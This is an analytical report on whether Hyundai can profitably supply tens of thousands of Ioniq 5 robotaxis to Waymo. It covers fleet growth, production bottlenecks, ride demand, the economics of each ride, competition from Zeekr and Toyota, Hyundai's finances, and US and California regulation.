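The cabin is adequate. Waymo praised its legroom, headroom and luggage space, but did so in a partnership announcement. CleanTechnica's writer thought the car comfortable for four people including the driver, or five "in a pinch". If Waymo keeps passengers out of the driver's seat, that leaves three comfortable places and a tight fourth. The car is therefore better suited to small groups, and Levin reported that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said the company wants different vehicles for different trips, contrasting a "date night" with a "soccer team".

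Durability is the least certain part of the case. In June 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. Divided among the roughly 4,000 vehicles it had a few months later, that is about 1,000 miles per car each week, or 52,000 a year, around four times what a typical American car covers. An Ioniq 5 doing the same work would pass 100,000 miles in less than two years. It would also need much more fast charging than most privately owned cars and have strangers getting in and out all day.

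Hyundai can learn from ordinary customers' cars how the battery and motors age, but it can learn less about powered doors that open dozens of times a day or backup brakes that almost never operate. Waymo has had Ioniq 5s on the road for only a little over a year and has published no maintenance record for them.

### Which step will limit output?

The Metaplant has ample capacity and is unlikely to delay the cars, although a shortage of a special part, such as the backup steering, could. In the first months of 2027, the main constraint will probably be Waymo's testing, because extra base vehicles will not add driverless rides until Waymo approves the model.

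After that, the most likely bottleneck is the Mesa plant. Waymo's fleet grew from just over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 to about 4,000 in October 2026, or roughly 150 a month. To reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported it plans to, Waymo would have to add about 1,100 a month, more than seven times as many. The plant would also have to equip replacements for Jaguars as they wear out. It may have been capable of working faster in the past if Waymo didn't want more cars at the time, but Waymo has yet to show that it can equip cars at anything like the new rate.

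The plant would also need 208,000 cameras, 64,000 lidars and 96,000 radars, as well as the computers, to fit the sixth-generation system to another 16,000 vehicles. The Ioniq 5 will have to share these parts, and the space in Mesa, with the Ojai. If the two models split the 16,000 equally, Waymo would put 8,000 Ioniq 5s into service by the end of 2027, even if Hyundai could build more.

Waymo's agreement with Toyota suggests one way around the bottleneck. Waymo (2026) announced in October that Toyota will assemble its own car and install Waymo's hardware at the same plant in Japan. No such arrangement has been made public for Georgia, so every Ioniq 5 still has to go through Arizona.

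An early indication of the plant's real speed should come soon. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. To reach that target, Waymo would have to add about 4,000 in the ten weeks after the report appeared, as many as it had added in its entire history until then.

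## Does Waymo need tens of thousands of cars, and must they come from Hyundai?

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, so it would have to grow several times larger to use tens of thousands of Ioniq 5s. It has grown quickly before. Press reports put the fleet at about 700 in October 2024. It had passed 1,500 by May 2025 and was about 2,500 in early 2026. *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others* (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024) reported new investment in the company in October 2024.

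The fleet doubled about once a year between May 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, Waymo would have about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027 and 18,000 at the end of 2028. DiMauro reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, which is more than a year ahead of this trend.

Waymo can afford the cars. In February, Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. At $125,000 per finished vehicle, Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Ojai, the 16,000 vehicles Waymo wants to add would cost $2 billion, less than half of the loan.

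But the loan is expensive. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet does not disclose how much of that loss is Waymo's. Whatever its share, Waymo has good reason not to buy cars before it has passengers for them.

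### Are there enough passengers?

Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and, according to Stumpf, averaged more than half a million paid rides a week by October. Its fleet grew 60% over that period but rides grew only about 25%, so daily rides per car fell from about 23 to about 18.

These averages count every car in the fleet, including those charging, under repair or out testing, so a forecast based on them already allows for spare cars.

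The fall is partly because Waymo opened in new cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a breakdown of the fleet from Bloomberg and Waymo. It lists at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and a few dozen in San Diego. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from California's regulator to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September.

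That works out to about 24 rides per car per day in California and 12 everywhere else. Both numbers are rough because most of the fleet counts are minimums, as is the half-million total. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a car gives far more rides in an established market than in a city Waymo has just entered.

The table shows how many weekly rides each size of fleet would provide at these rates. All the ride totals are calculations.

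| Fleet | 12 rides per car per day | 18 rides per car per day | 24 rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 0.3 million | 0.5 million | 0.7 million |
| 8,000 (target for end of 2026) | 0.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| 20,000 (target for end of 2027) | 1.7 million | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |
| 50,000 (Gasgoo's figure for Hyundai alone) | 4.2 million | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |

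Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that the company would pass one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). At 18 rides per car per day, that would take about 8,000 cars, the fleet Waymo reportedly wants by the same date. The two targets are consistent, but Waymo will probably miss the one for rides. It added about 100,000 weekly rides in the eight months to October and would have to add almost 500,000 more in the last ten weeks of the year.

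A shortage of cars does not seem to have held Waymo back in California. Its cars there drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also offers explanations more favourable to Waymo. Cars may have been driving empty to prepare for service in new areas, or Waymo may have been using them less efficiently after it stopped carrying passengers on freeways for more than two months. Waymo resumed freeway service at the end of July, and its rides in September were 24% above the average for July and August. They were also 50% higher than in September 2025, though only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

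Demand in the newer cities is harder to judge. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people between February and early August, while it was still admitting riders from a waiting list. It had about 100 cars there in September. If 100 cars had each given 18 rides a day for those six months, the average customer would have taken about two rides. People may have tried the service out of curiosity and gone back to their own cars, or they may have wanted more rides than so few cars could provide.

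### Where would the cars go?

Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists another 15 as "up next", according to Hong. (Waymo counted 14 in September, but Herger counted 15 then by treating San José separately, so the increase may not be a new city.) A fleet of 20,000 cars would average 667 per city across all 30. In September, only San Francisco and Los Angeles clearly had more than that. A fleet of 50,000 would average 1,667 per city, well above San Francisco's fleet, Waymo's largest.

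Larger service areas would use some of the cars. Waymo has about 2.4 cars per square mile across the roughly 1,600 square miles in Herger's breakdown. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). At the existing density, an expansion of that size needs about 600 cars.

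Waymo could also put more cars in the areas it already serves. Los Angeles had about 7.5 per square mile in September, more than any other city. If Waymo matched that density across its whole enlarged territory, it would need nearly 14,000 cars. That density is optimistic, because Phoenix had fewer than 1.5 per square mile after years of service. Even 14,000 falls short of 20,000, so to use that many, Waymo would have to enter new cities as well as add cars in its existing ones.

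In August, California's regulator approved an expansion of Waymo's permitted territory to 18 counties, and the number of census tracts in Waymo's filings rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Hubbard treats this as a statement of intent, since the public data does not show where in that territory the rides took place.

Finding enough riders for 20,000 cars therefore looks achievable, though probably not by the end of 2027. At 18 rides per car per day, it would take seven times California's September demand. Finding enough for 50,000 cars would take more than 17 times California's September demand, which would require robotaxis to become an ordinary way to travel in dozens of large cities.

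### How many could be Hyundais?

Waymo also has to replace its Jaguar I-Paces, because Jaguar has stopped making the model. In May 2025, Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles and planned to add about 2,000 more Jaguars, so about 3,500 of its cars are probably I-Paces now. Many will wear out before the end of the decade.

Suppose Waymo has 20,000 cars in 2030 and no Jaguars. At most about 500 of its current vehicles would still be in service, and it would have bought the other 19,500 since October 2026. Even if Hyundai had supplied all of those, it would have sold Waymo slightly fewer than the 20,000 cars that "tens of thousands" implies.

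If Hyundai supplied half of the vehicles Waymo bought, Waymo would have to buy 40,000 in total. At 18 rides per car per day, a fleet that size would provide about 5 million rides a week, ten times as many as in October 2026. Waymo would reach 40,000 vehicles in early 2030 if its fleet kept doubling every year.

Muñoz's figure is therefore plausible if it covers deliveries until about 2030 and Waymo keeps growing at its recent rate. It is much less plausible if Waymo levels off at 20,000 cars or buys most of its vehicles from other manufacturers. Replacing worn-out cars could also bring Hyundai orders later. A fleet of 40,000 cars that each lasted five years would eventually need 8,000 replacements a year, even without growing.

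### The Chinese-built van

The Ojai is the main competitor to Hyundai's Ioniq 5 for Waymo's orders in the United States. It is ahead because it already carries public passengers, while Waymo is still testing the Ioniq 5.

The van's weakness is that it is made in China. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds it in Ningbo and ships the body to the United States without a self-driving system or the equipment to connect it to the internet. Workers in Mesa then add that equipment and the Waymo Driver.

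Importing a bare van reduces the tariff bill but does not eliminate it. The United States raised its duty on Chinese electric cars to 100% in September 2024. If customs officials treat the van as a car, Waymo pays that duty on the bare van's value, but not on the equipment it adds in Arizona. A hypothetical $30,000 bare van would cost $60,000 after the duty, before any other import charges. An Ioniq 5 built in Georgia incurs duties only on its imported parts.

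A company with $21 billion of new money can pay a tariff, but it cannot pay its way out of a ban. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, on the grounds that a foreign government could use it to collect data or interfere with vehicles. The rule covers two kinds of technology:

- the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, for example by mobile network, Wi-Fi or satellite
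- the software that drives an automated car

The software ban starts with the 2027 model year and the communications hardware ban with the 2030 model year. The rule does not cover the ordinary code that controls a motor or a brake. Starting with the 2027 model year, it also bars companies under Chinese control from selling connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

Waymo writes the driving software and installs the communications equipment in Arizona, so the van it imports from Zeekr contains neither of the things the rule prohibits. The ban on Chinese-controlled sellers could be a bigger problem, because its effect depends on whether regulators consider Zeekr or Waymo the maker of the finished vehicle. Waymo argues that Zeekr supplies only a base vehicle and has no access to the driving system or its data.

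Political opposition could still end the arrangement even if it complies with the present rule. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026, senators criticised Waymo for using a Chinese-made vehicle. Congress could ban vehicles from Chinese-controlled companies regardless of the equipment they carry on arrival, or the Commerce Department could widen its own rule. Either change could stop Waymo's supply of vans without naming the company.

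Hyundai would clearly benefit from a wider ban, but the effect on its sales would depend on whether Waymo could keep the Ojais it had already imported. If Waymo could keep them, it would need Ioniq 5s only for growth and replacements. Otherwise, it would need Ioniq 5s urgently, and the Mesa plant would have to equip enough of them to replace the Ojais.

### Toyota's agreement

Toyota is Hyundai's strongest competitor for these orders outside the United States. Waymo and Toyota's agreement of 30 October 2026 covers the bZ4X, an electric SUV that Toyota will build and equip at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City. Waymo plans to begin testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and to send them to the United Kingdom and "other Waymo-serviced markets" in later years.

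Building and equipping the car in one place gives Toyota an advantage in these markets. An Ioniq 5 for Tokyo would go from Georgia to Arizona for its sensors and then across the Pacific. Waymo could fit its system to Hyundais abroad, but it would first need another plant there. Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore also drive on the left. Toyota already makes right-hand-drive cars for Japan, whereas Hyundai built the Metaplant mainly to supply the United States, where cars are left-hand drive.

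The bZ4X is close enough to the Ioniq 5 to replace it in most roles. Waymo's version has automatic doors, a powered tailgate and generous rear legroom, much the same features Waymo has praised in the Hyundai. The main argument for buying both is therefore supply and location.

Toyota and Waymo will also keep exploring automated driving for cars that people own. If Toyota hopes to offer the technology to its own customers, it might accept a thin margin on robotaxis. However, the announcement gives no number of vehicles, so Toyota's commitment is even vaguer than Hyundai's. Toyota and Waymo reached a preliminary agreement in April 2025 and have yet to start testing the fleet, while tests of the Ioniq 5 are well under way.

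### Who has the stronger hand?

Waymo currently has the stronger bargaining position. It has a van in service, another carmaker preparing a car, and no known obligation to buy a minimum number of Ioniq 5s. It decides how to divide its sensors and its space in Mesa between models. Hyundai has spare capacity and a version of the Ioniq 5 that it could not easily sell to the public. Waymo can wait a few months for a better price more easily than Hyundai can find another customer of the same size.

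Hyundai's Ioniq 5 is the only car in Waymo's announced line-up that is both still in production and assembled in the United States. Waymo could not replace it quickly. It signed with Hyundai in October 2024 and, more than two years later, had not announced any driverless trips in the car. If a new American supplier took as long, an agreement reached today would produce no ordinary passenger service before 2029. That gives Hyundai some protection against suddenly losing the business, if the Ioniq 5 passes its tests.

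If Washington acted against the Ojai, Waymo would depend on Hyundai for nearly all its growth in its largest market, at least until Toyota could spare cars for export to America. Those cars would be subject to import duties that cars built in Georgia avoid. Waymo presumably sees this danger, which is a good reason to order a substantial number of Ioniq 5s even if it prefers the Ojai. For the same reason, it has little incentive to let Hyundai become its only supplier.

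Hyundai's prospects abroad are weaker than Muñoz implies when he talks about exports. It will probably lose Japan entirely to Toyota. Toyota is also likely to win the United Kingdom in the long run. But the bZ4X will not arrive until after 2027, so Hyundai could supply London first if it keeps to its schedule. Singapore, where Waymo has announced plans, would suit Toyota for the same reasons as Japan.

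Canada and continental Europe are better prospects for Hyundai. Canada drives on the right and is close to both Georgia and Arizona. In Europe, Waymo has announced an expansion to Spain, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists France, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the countries it is preparing to enter. The list also includes South Korea, where Hyundai would have the home advantage that Toyota has in Japan. But Herger writes an enthusiast's blog, and a company can prepare for a country for years without carrying anyone there. Hyundai therefore cannot count on these markets for much of its volume before 2030, so most of the tens of thousands of cars would have to carry passengers in American cities.

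## Can Hyundai and Waymo make money on these cars?

Hyundai makes money on a robotaxi if Waymo pays more for the base vehicle than it costs to build, and Hyundai knows soon after delivery whether it made a profit. Waymo pays for the car up front and has to recover the cost from fares over several years. Neither company has published figures that show whether it will make money, but rough calculations show how much each could gain or lose.

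### What does "already profitable" mean?

Muñoz said in San Jose that building robotaxis was already profitable and was becoming "a business unit on itself", according to Popa. Hyundai had not yet begun its promised deliveries for Waymo's service, so the profit cannot have come from the tens of thousands of cars. Neither Popa nor 金融界, which repeats the claim, gives the amount of the profit.

Hyundai could have made some money by then from engineering work. A customer that wants a special version of a car often pays the carmaker to develop it. To use invented numbers, if Waymo paid $100 million for work on backup steering and brakes that cost Hyundai $80 million, Hyundai would have made $20 million before shipping any production cars. It may also have sold test cars at a profit. Hyundai builds Ioniq 5s for Motional too, but profit on those cars is worth less to Hyundai because it also bears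 a share of Motional's losses.

The answer also depends on whether Hyundai counts the cars' share of its fixed costs. With spare capacity at the Metaplant, Hyundai could reasonably accept an order that didn't cover its full share of those costs and still call it profitable.

Development costs matter even more to Hyundai if Waymo did not pay for them. Engineering work costing $100 million would add $2,000 to the cost of each car if Hyundai built 50,000, but $20,000 if it built only 5,000. The extra $20,000 per car would probably make an otherwise profitable order lose money.

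Hyundai's accounts do not show whether robotaxis make money, because they do not list robotaxis separately. 송 (2026), in *현대차, 3분기 영업익 5.5% 증가…연간 판매·영업이익률 목표 하향[컨콜]*, reports the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue as 33.1 trillion won from vehicles and 12.1 trillion won from finance and other businesses. Hyundai may not start reporting robotaxis separately soon, because the international accounting rules that South Korea has adopted generally require a company to do so only when a business reaches 10% of revenue, profit or assets.

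Company filings show that Hyundai's affiliates in robotics, self-driving and air mobility, including Motional, accumulated 2.21 trillion won in losses over five years, according to Dallas Express' *Hyundai’s $1.5B Bet Puts Robots And Robotaxis In Focus* (2026). This does not contradict Muñoz, who was talking about building cars for self-driving companies, which is much cheaper than running one.

Most likely, Hyundai had covered the cost of its work so far and had priced the Waymo cars to earn a margin. That is good news for Hyundai, but it is little evidence of how much the company will earn on each production car.

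### How much is the order worth to Hyundai?

A $2.5 billion contract would add about 0.9% to Hyundai's annual revenue if Hyundai delivered the 50,000 cars over two years, though Gasgoo thought it would give the company "a significant revenue boost". The contract would be worth 3.35 trillion won, or 1.68 trillion a year, at the exchange rate of about 1,342 won to the dollar in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor reports 5.5% rise in Q3 operating profit, beats forecasts* (2026). Hyundai's revenue was 95.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026, or about 190 trillion a year at that rate.

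The table shows the calculated profit Hyundai would make at different operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) if it sold 25,000 cars a year at $50,000 each. The last column compares that profit with Hyundai's annual operating profit, which is about 10.7 trillion won at the rate of the first nine months of 2026.

| Operating margin on the cars | Profit per car | Profit per year | Compared with Hyundai's total |
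|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,500 | $38 million | 0.5% |
| 6% (close to Hyundai's present margin) | $3,000 | $75 million | 0.9% |
| 9% (close to its target for 2030) | $4,500 | $113 million | 1.4% |
| 15% | $7,500 | $188 million | 2.4% |

Those results are based on the fastest schedule anyone has reported. At 4,000 cars a year and a 6% margin, Hyundai would make about $12 million a year, too little for investors to notice.

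Hyundai lost about 50,000 vehicles of production to a strike in August, according to a brokerage analyst quoted in *Hyundai's AI ambitions face investor reality check* (Lee, 2026). That is about as many cars as it reportedly hopes to sell Waymo by 2028.

At a 6% margin, one unexpected warranty repair costing $1,500 would take half the profit on a car. Robotaxis drive several times as many miles as private cars, so the warranty terms could matter as much as the price, and the companies have not disclosed either. The high mileage also means the cars will need many replacement parts, which Hyundai could sell at a profit.

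Muñoz says some other customers are interested, but even five contracts of this size running at once would bring in less than 5% of Hyundai's revenue.

### What does a finished robotaxi cost?

Each car costs Waymo much more than Hyundai's price because Waymo also has to supply and install the Waymo Driver. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 for a finished Ojai is the most useful guide. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent estimate for the Ioniq 5, but a rough one is possible.

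Suppose again that a $30,000 bare van costs Waymo $60,000 after duty. If Morgan Stanley's estimate includes the duty, that leaves $65,000 for Waymo's equipment and installation. A $50,000 Ioniq 5 with the same equipment would cost $115,000. If the estimate excludes the duty, the equipment and installation cost $95,000, and the finished Ioniq 5 would cost $145,000.

In both cases, the Hyundai costs Waymo $10,000 less than the van after duty. The two cost the same if the bare van is worth $25,000, and the van is cheaper if it is worth less than that. Popa calls the Ojai Waymo's "cheaper" robotaxi, but may be comparing it with the old Jaguars. The Hyundai and the van are probably close enough in price that supply and politics will matter more to Waymo's choice.

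Chinese robotaxis are much cheaper. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for one to cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*). That figure covers only parts, so the true gap is smaller than it looks, but it still suggests that Waymo's equipment could become much cheaper.

A finished Ioniq 5 for $75,000 would be a big improvement. If the base vehicle costs $50,000, Waymo would have to supply and install its whole system for $25,000, more than 60% below the lower of the two estimates above.

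### What does each ride cost Waymo?

A car that gives 18 rides a day, roughly Waymo's recent average, gives 32,850 rides in five years. If it costs $125,000 and is worth nothing after that, the vehicle cost is about $3.80 per ride. At $75,000, it is about $2.30.

An expensive robotaxi can still provide cheap rides because it has no driver to pay. A human driver who costs $25 an hour and completes two rides in that time adds $12.50 to the cost of each ride, more than three times what the $125,000 vehicle adds.

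Five years is a demanding assumption, however, because the car would have covered about 260,000 miles by then at the fleet's recent mileage. If it lasted only three years, the vehicle cost would rise to about $6.30 per ride, so early wear would cost Waymo far more than a slightly higher purchase price.

Besides buying the car, Waymo has to charge, clean, insure and park it, and pay staff who can help it remotely when it gets stuck. Alphabet does not publish these costs, so the table uses assumptions for every cost except the price of the car. The distance per ride comes from Waymo's mileage and ride totals and includes driving without a passenger.

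| Cost | Assumption | Per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $125,000 over five years | $3.81 |
| Interest | 9% a year on an average of half the price | $0.86 |
| Electricity | 8 miles at 2.5 miles per kilowatt-hour and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.64 |
| Repairs and tyres | 10 cents a mile | $0.80 |
| Cleaning | $20 a day | $1.11 |
| Remote staff | One person for every 20 cars, at $40 an hour | $2.67 |
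| Insurance | $10,000 a year | $1.52 |
| Depot space | $15 a day | $0.83 |
| Total | | $12.24 |

The total could easily be several dollars too high or too low. It depends especially on how many cars each remote worker can look after. With one worker for every 10 cars instead of 20, the total would be almost $15.

Most of these costs are the same each day however busy the car is, so the total cost per ride depends heavily on the number of rides. At 24 rides a day, about the rate in California in September, it falls to about $9.50. At 12, roughly the rate elsewhere, it rises to about $17.60. Cutting the price of the car to $75,000 would lower the cost to about $10.40 at 18 rides a day. Waymo would therefore save more per ride by giving six extra rides a day than by buying its cars for $50,000 less.

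Waymo's fares vary with distance and demand, and Alphabet does not publish an average. If the average were $15, a car giving 24 rides a day would earn about $5.50 on each, while one giving 12 would lose about $2.60 on each. At $20, both would cover these costs. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo offers its service through Uber, which presumably takes a share of the fare.

Hyundai might get a decent price. By these numbers, an extra $5,000 on the base vehicle would cost Waymo about 15 cents per ride before interest, but it would raise Hyundai's profit from $3,000 to $8,000 per car in the 6% case. Waymo would still resist, because $5,000 on each of 50,000 cars is $250 million. But saving that money would be a false economy if the cheaper car broke down more often or wore out a year early.

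### Why does Waymo still lose money?

Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, Hong reports. The division's revenue of $372 million is a poor guide to Waymo's fares. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 6.5 million a quarter, so if all the revenue came from fares, the average ride would cost $57, which is implausibly high for a city taxi trip. Much of the revenue must come from the division's other businesses, such as internet services.

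The cars account for very little of the loss. If 4,000 vehicles cost $125,000 each and last five years, they depreciate by $25 million a quarter. Even the full cost of $12.24 per ride comes to only about $80 million for the quarter, before subtracting fares. If Waymo accounts for half of the division's loss, which is a guess, it lost about $1 billion in the quarter. Most of that would have to be the cost of developing the technology, testing it and opening in new cities.

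A bigger fleet can spread those costs over more rides, but it would have to be very big. If Waymo earned $5 per ride after the costs in the table, 20,000 cars giving 18 rides a day each would earn it about $165 million a quarter. To cover $1 billion a quarter, it would need more than 120,000 cars, or about 60,000 if it earned $10 per ride. So Waymo could make money on every Ioniq 5 and still lose money as a company for years, unless it spent less on development and expansion.

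Waymo's orders from Hyundai depend on backers who are willing to fund those losses. Alphabet can afford them, as it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter after absorbing the whole division's loss. But Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value on 29 October. Analysts mainly blamed its search business, though Hong also describes shareholders as punishing Alphabet for its spending. Waymo now relies more on outside investors and lenders, who may be less patient if rides don't grow as fast as the fleet.

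### What worries Hyundai's investors?

Hyundai's shares fell about 60%, from 783,000 won on 1 June 2026 to below 320,000 won by 12 October, according to *Hyundai Motor's tech bets face headwinds as core business loses steam* (Lee, 2026). Foreign investors' stake in the company fell from more than 35% in January to about 24% in early September.

The timing suggests that foreign investors were not selling because of robotaxis. Foreign ownership was already below 25% by early July, according to Kiwoom Securities analyst Shin Yoon-chul in Lee's *Hyundai Motor's robotics momentum overshadowed by sales decline* (2026), so nearly all of the selling happened more than two months before Muñoz spoke in San Jose. Lee attributes the record share price in June mainly to excitement about Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, and the later fall to weak car sales.

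Investors had plenty to worry about in Hyundai's core business. The table shows second-quarter results from Hyundai Motor (2026) and third-quarter results from 송, with changes from the same quarter of 2025.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles sold | 991,885 (down 6.9%) | 920,710 (down 11.3%) |
| Revenue | 49.2 trillion won (up 1.9%) | 45.1 trillion won (down 3.4%) |
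| Operating profit | 2.85 trillion won (down 20.8%) | 2.68 trillion won (up 5.5%) |
| Operating margin | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Net profit | 2.89 trillion won (down 11.2%) | 1.93 trillion won (down 24.2%) |

Hyundai blamed the fall in second-quarter operating profit on disruption at suppliers, expensive raw materials and stronger competition. Lee also cites US tariffs, which are 15% on imported cars. Hyundai doesn't pay the tariff on the cars it builds in Georgia, but it still imports many others.

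Hyundai's third-quarter operating profit beat the forecast of 2.4 trillion won that Reuters cites, but the exchange rate helped. Lee explains in *Hyundai Motor's Q3 operating profit rises 5.5% despite external challenges* (2026) that the dollar averaged 1,423 won, 2.8% more than a year earlier, which makes American sales worth more in won. Hyundai also cut costs and sold more hybrids. Its operating profit for the first nine months was still 17.7% lower than in the same period of 2025, according to 이데일리's *현대차, 3분기 매출 줄고 영업익 늘었다…영업익 2.6조(상보)* (2026).

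With those results, Hyundai lowered its 2026 operating margin target from 6.3–7.3% to 5.5–6.5%. It also cut its planned 2026 investment in the car business by 1.8 trillion won, slightly more than Waymo would pay it in a year under the reported $2.5 billion deal.

Some investors have doubts about self-driving, mainly about Hyundai's own technology. Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, told Lee that the share price reflected "growing doubts" about whether Hyundai could build an independent business in cars defined by their software. Hyundai's software subsidiary, 42dot, lost 705.5 billion won between 2021 and 2025. Selling cars to Waymo doesn't remove those doubts, because Waymo supplies the software and collects the fares.

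The order would also do little to help Hyundai keep its promise to raise its operating margin above 9% by 2030. At its present revenue, Hyundai would need about 5.7 trillion won of extra profit a year to go from 6% to 9%. Even at a generous 15% margin, the reported Waymo deal would provide about 0.25 trillion won a year, less than a twentieth of that.

Hyundai Motor Group plans to reach the target through a wider range of hybrids and lower costs, without relying on robotaxis. It aims to bring the cost of sales, as a share of revenue, 3 percentage points below its previous goal. In the third quarter, however, that share rose 1.5 points from a year earlier to 83.8%. Shin told shareholders in July that "expectations for new businesses" were unlikely to bring foreign investors back.

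## Where may the cars carry passengers, and what does the safety record allow?

No US federal rule limits how many Ioniq 5s Waymo may run without drivers. Each state decides whether driverless cars may carry passengers and on which roads. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The cars Hyundai hopes to export will need approval almost country by country. The only approval valid across the European Union covers just 1,500 cars of each type a year.

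### Why the steering wheel matters

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for the design and equipment of new vehicles, including brakes, mirrors and lights. A carmaker certifies for itself that a model meets the standards and does not need the agency's permission to sell it. Waymo's Ioniq 5 keeps the steering wheel and pedals of the ordinary model. The standards require a car to have certain controls, but they don't require a person to use them.

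Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does need permission because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, as TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains. It applied under Part 555, the regulations that let NHTSA exempt small numbers of vehicles from federal safety standards. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* that the agency exempted Zoox from eight of these standards on 30 July 2026. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until the exemption ends on 31 July 2028. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that this was NHTSA's first Part 555 exemption for a driverless passenger vehicle without manual controls. The agency granted it after finding the vehicle as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

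Removing the controls from the Ioniq 5 would make room for another comfortable seat, but the cap of 2,500 cars a year would then apply, and Hyundai would need eight years to supply 20,000. Waymo can order as many cars as it likes if they keep the steering wheel, even though passengers may not touch it.

Ignoring the exemption process is risky. Tesla put its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel, on the road in Austin without an exemption, and NHTSA was investigating by September, according to Bode (2026).

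The Ioniq 5 needs no exemption, but that advantage may not last. In June, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The agency told Reason that it also plans to remove requirements for gear shifters, windscreen wipers and defrosters in such vehicles (*The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026). After these changes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA. That would help Zoox and Tesla more than Hyundai.

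The administration is also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These could affect Waymo more, since they would presumably apply to any driverless car, with or without a steering wheel.

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would override state laws on driverless cars and let carmakers leave out manual controls (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February, with every Democrat opposed (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). A separate draft would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year (AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*).

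Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that by June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act. A different committee had approved national rules for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2, but those rules would not cover robotaxis. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

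### California's freeway ban

Without a national law, passenger robotaxis operate under a patchwork of state laws (Marquette, 2026, *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*). New York State, for example, has traditionally required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and none of Waymo's 15 cities is in the state.

California accounts for roughly 70% of Waymo's rides. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where cars may drive themselves. Waymo already has permission to operate in far more territory than its current fleet needs.

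On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, which led the company to stop using freeways until the end of July. Before resuming, it updated its software to handle road closures better, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The three on 9 November probably involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, dates that episode to 5 November, but on 17 November the local broadcaster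 KQED placed it in the previous week, which fits the 9th.) The day after the Burlingame episode, police slowed all traffic on Interstate 280, and a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass them.

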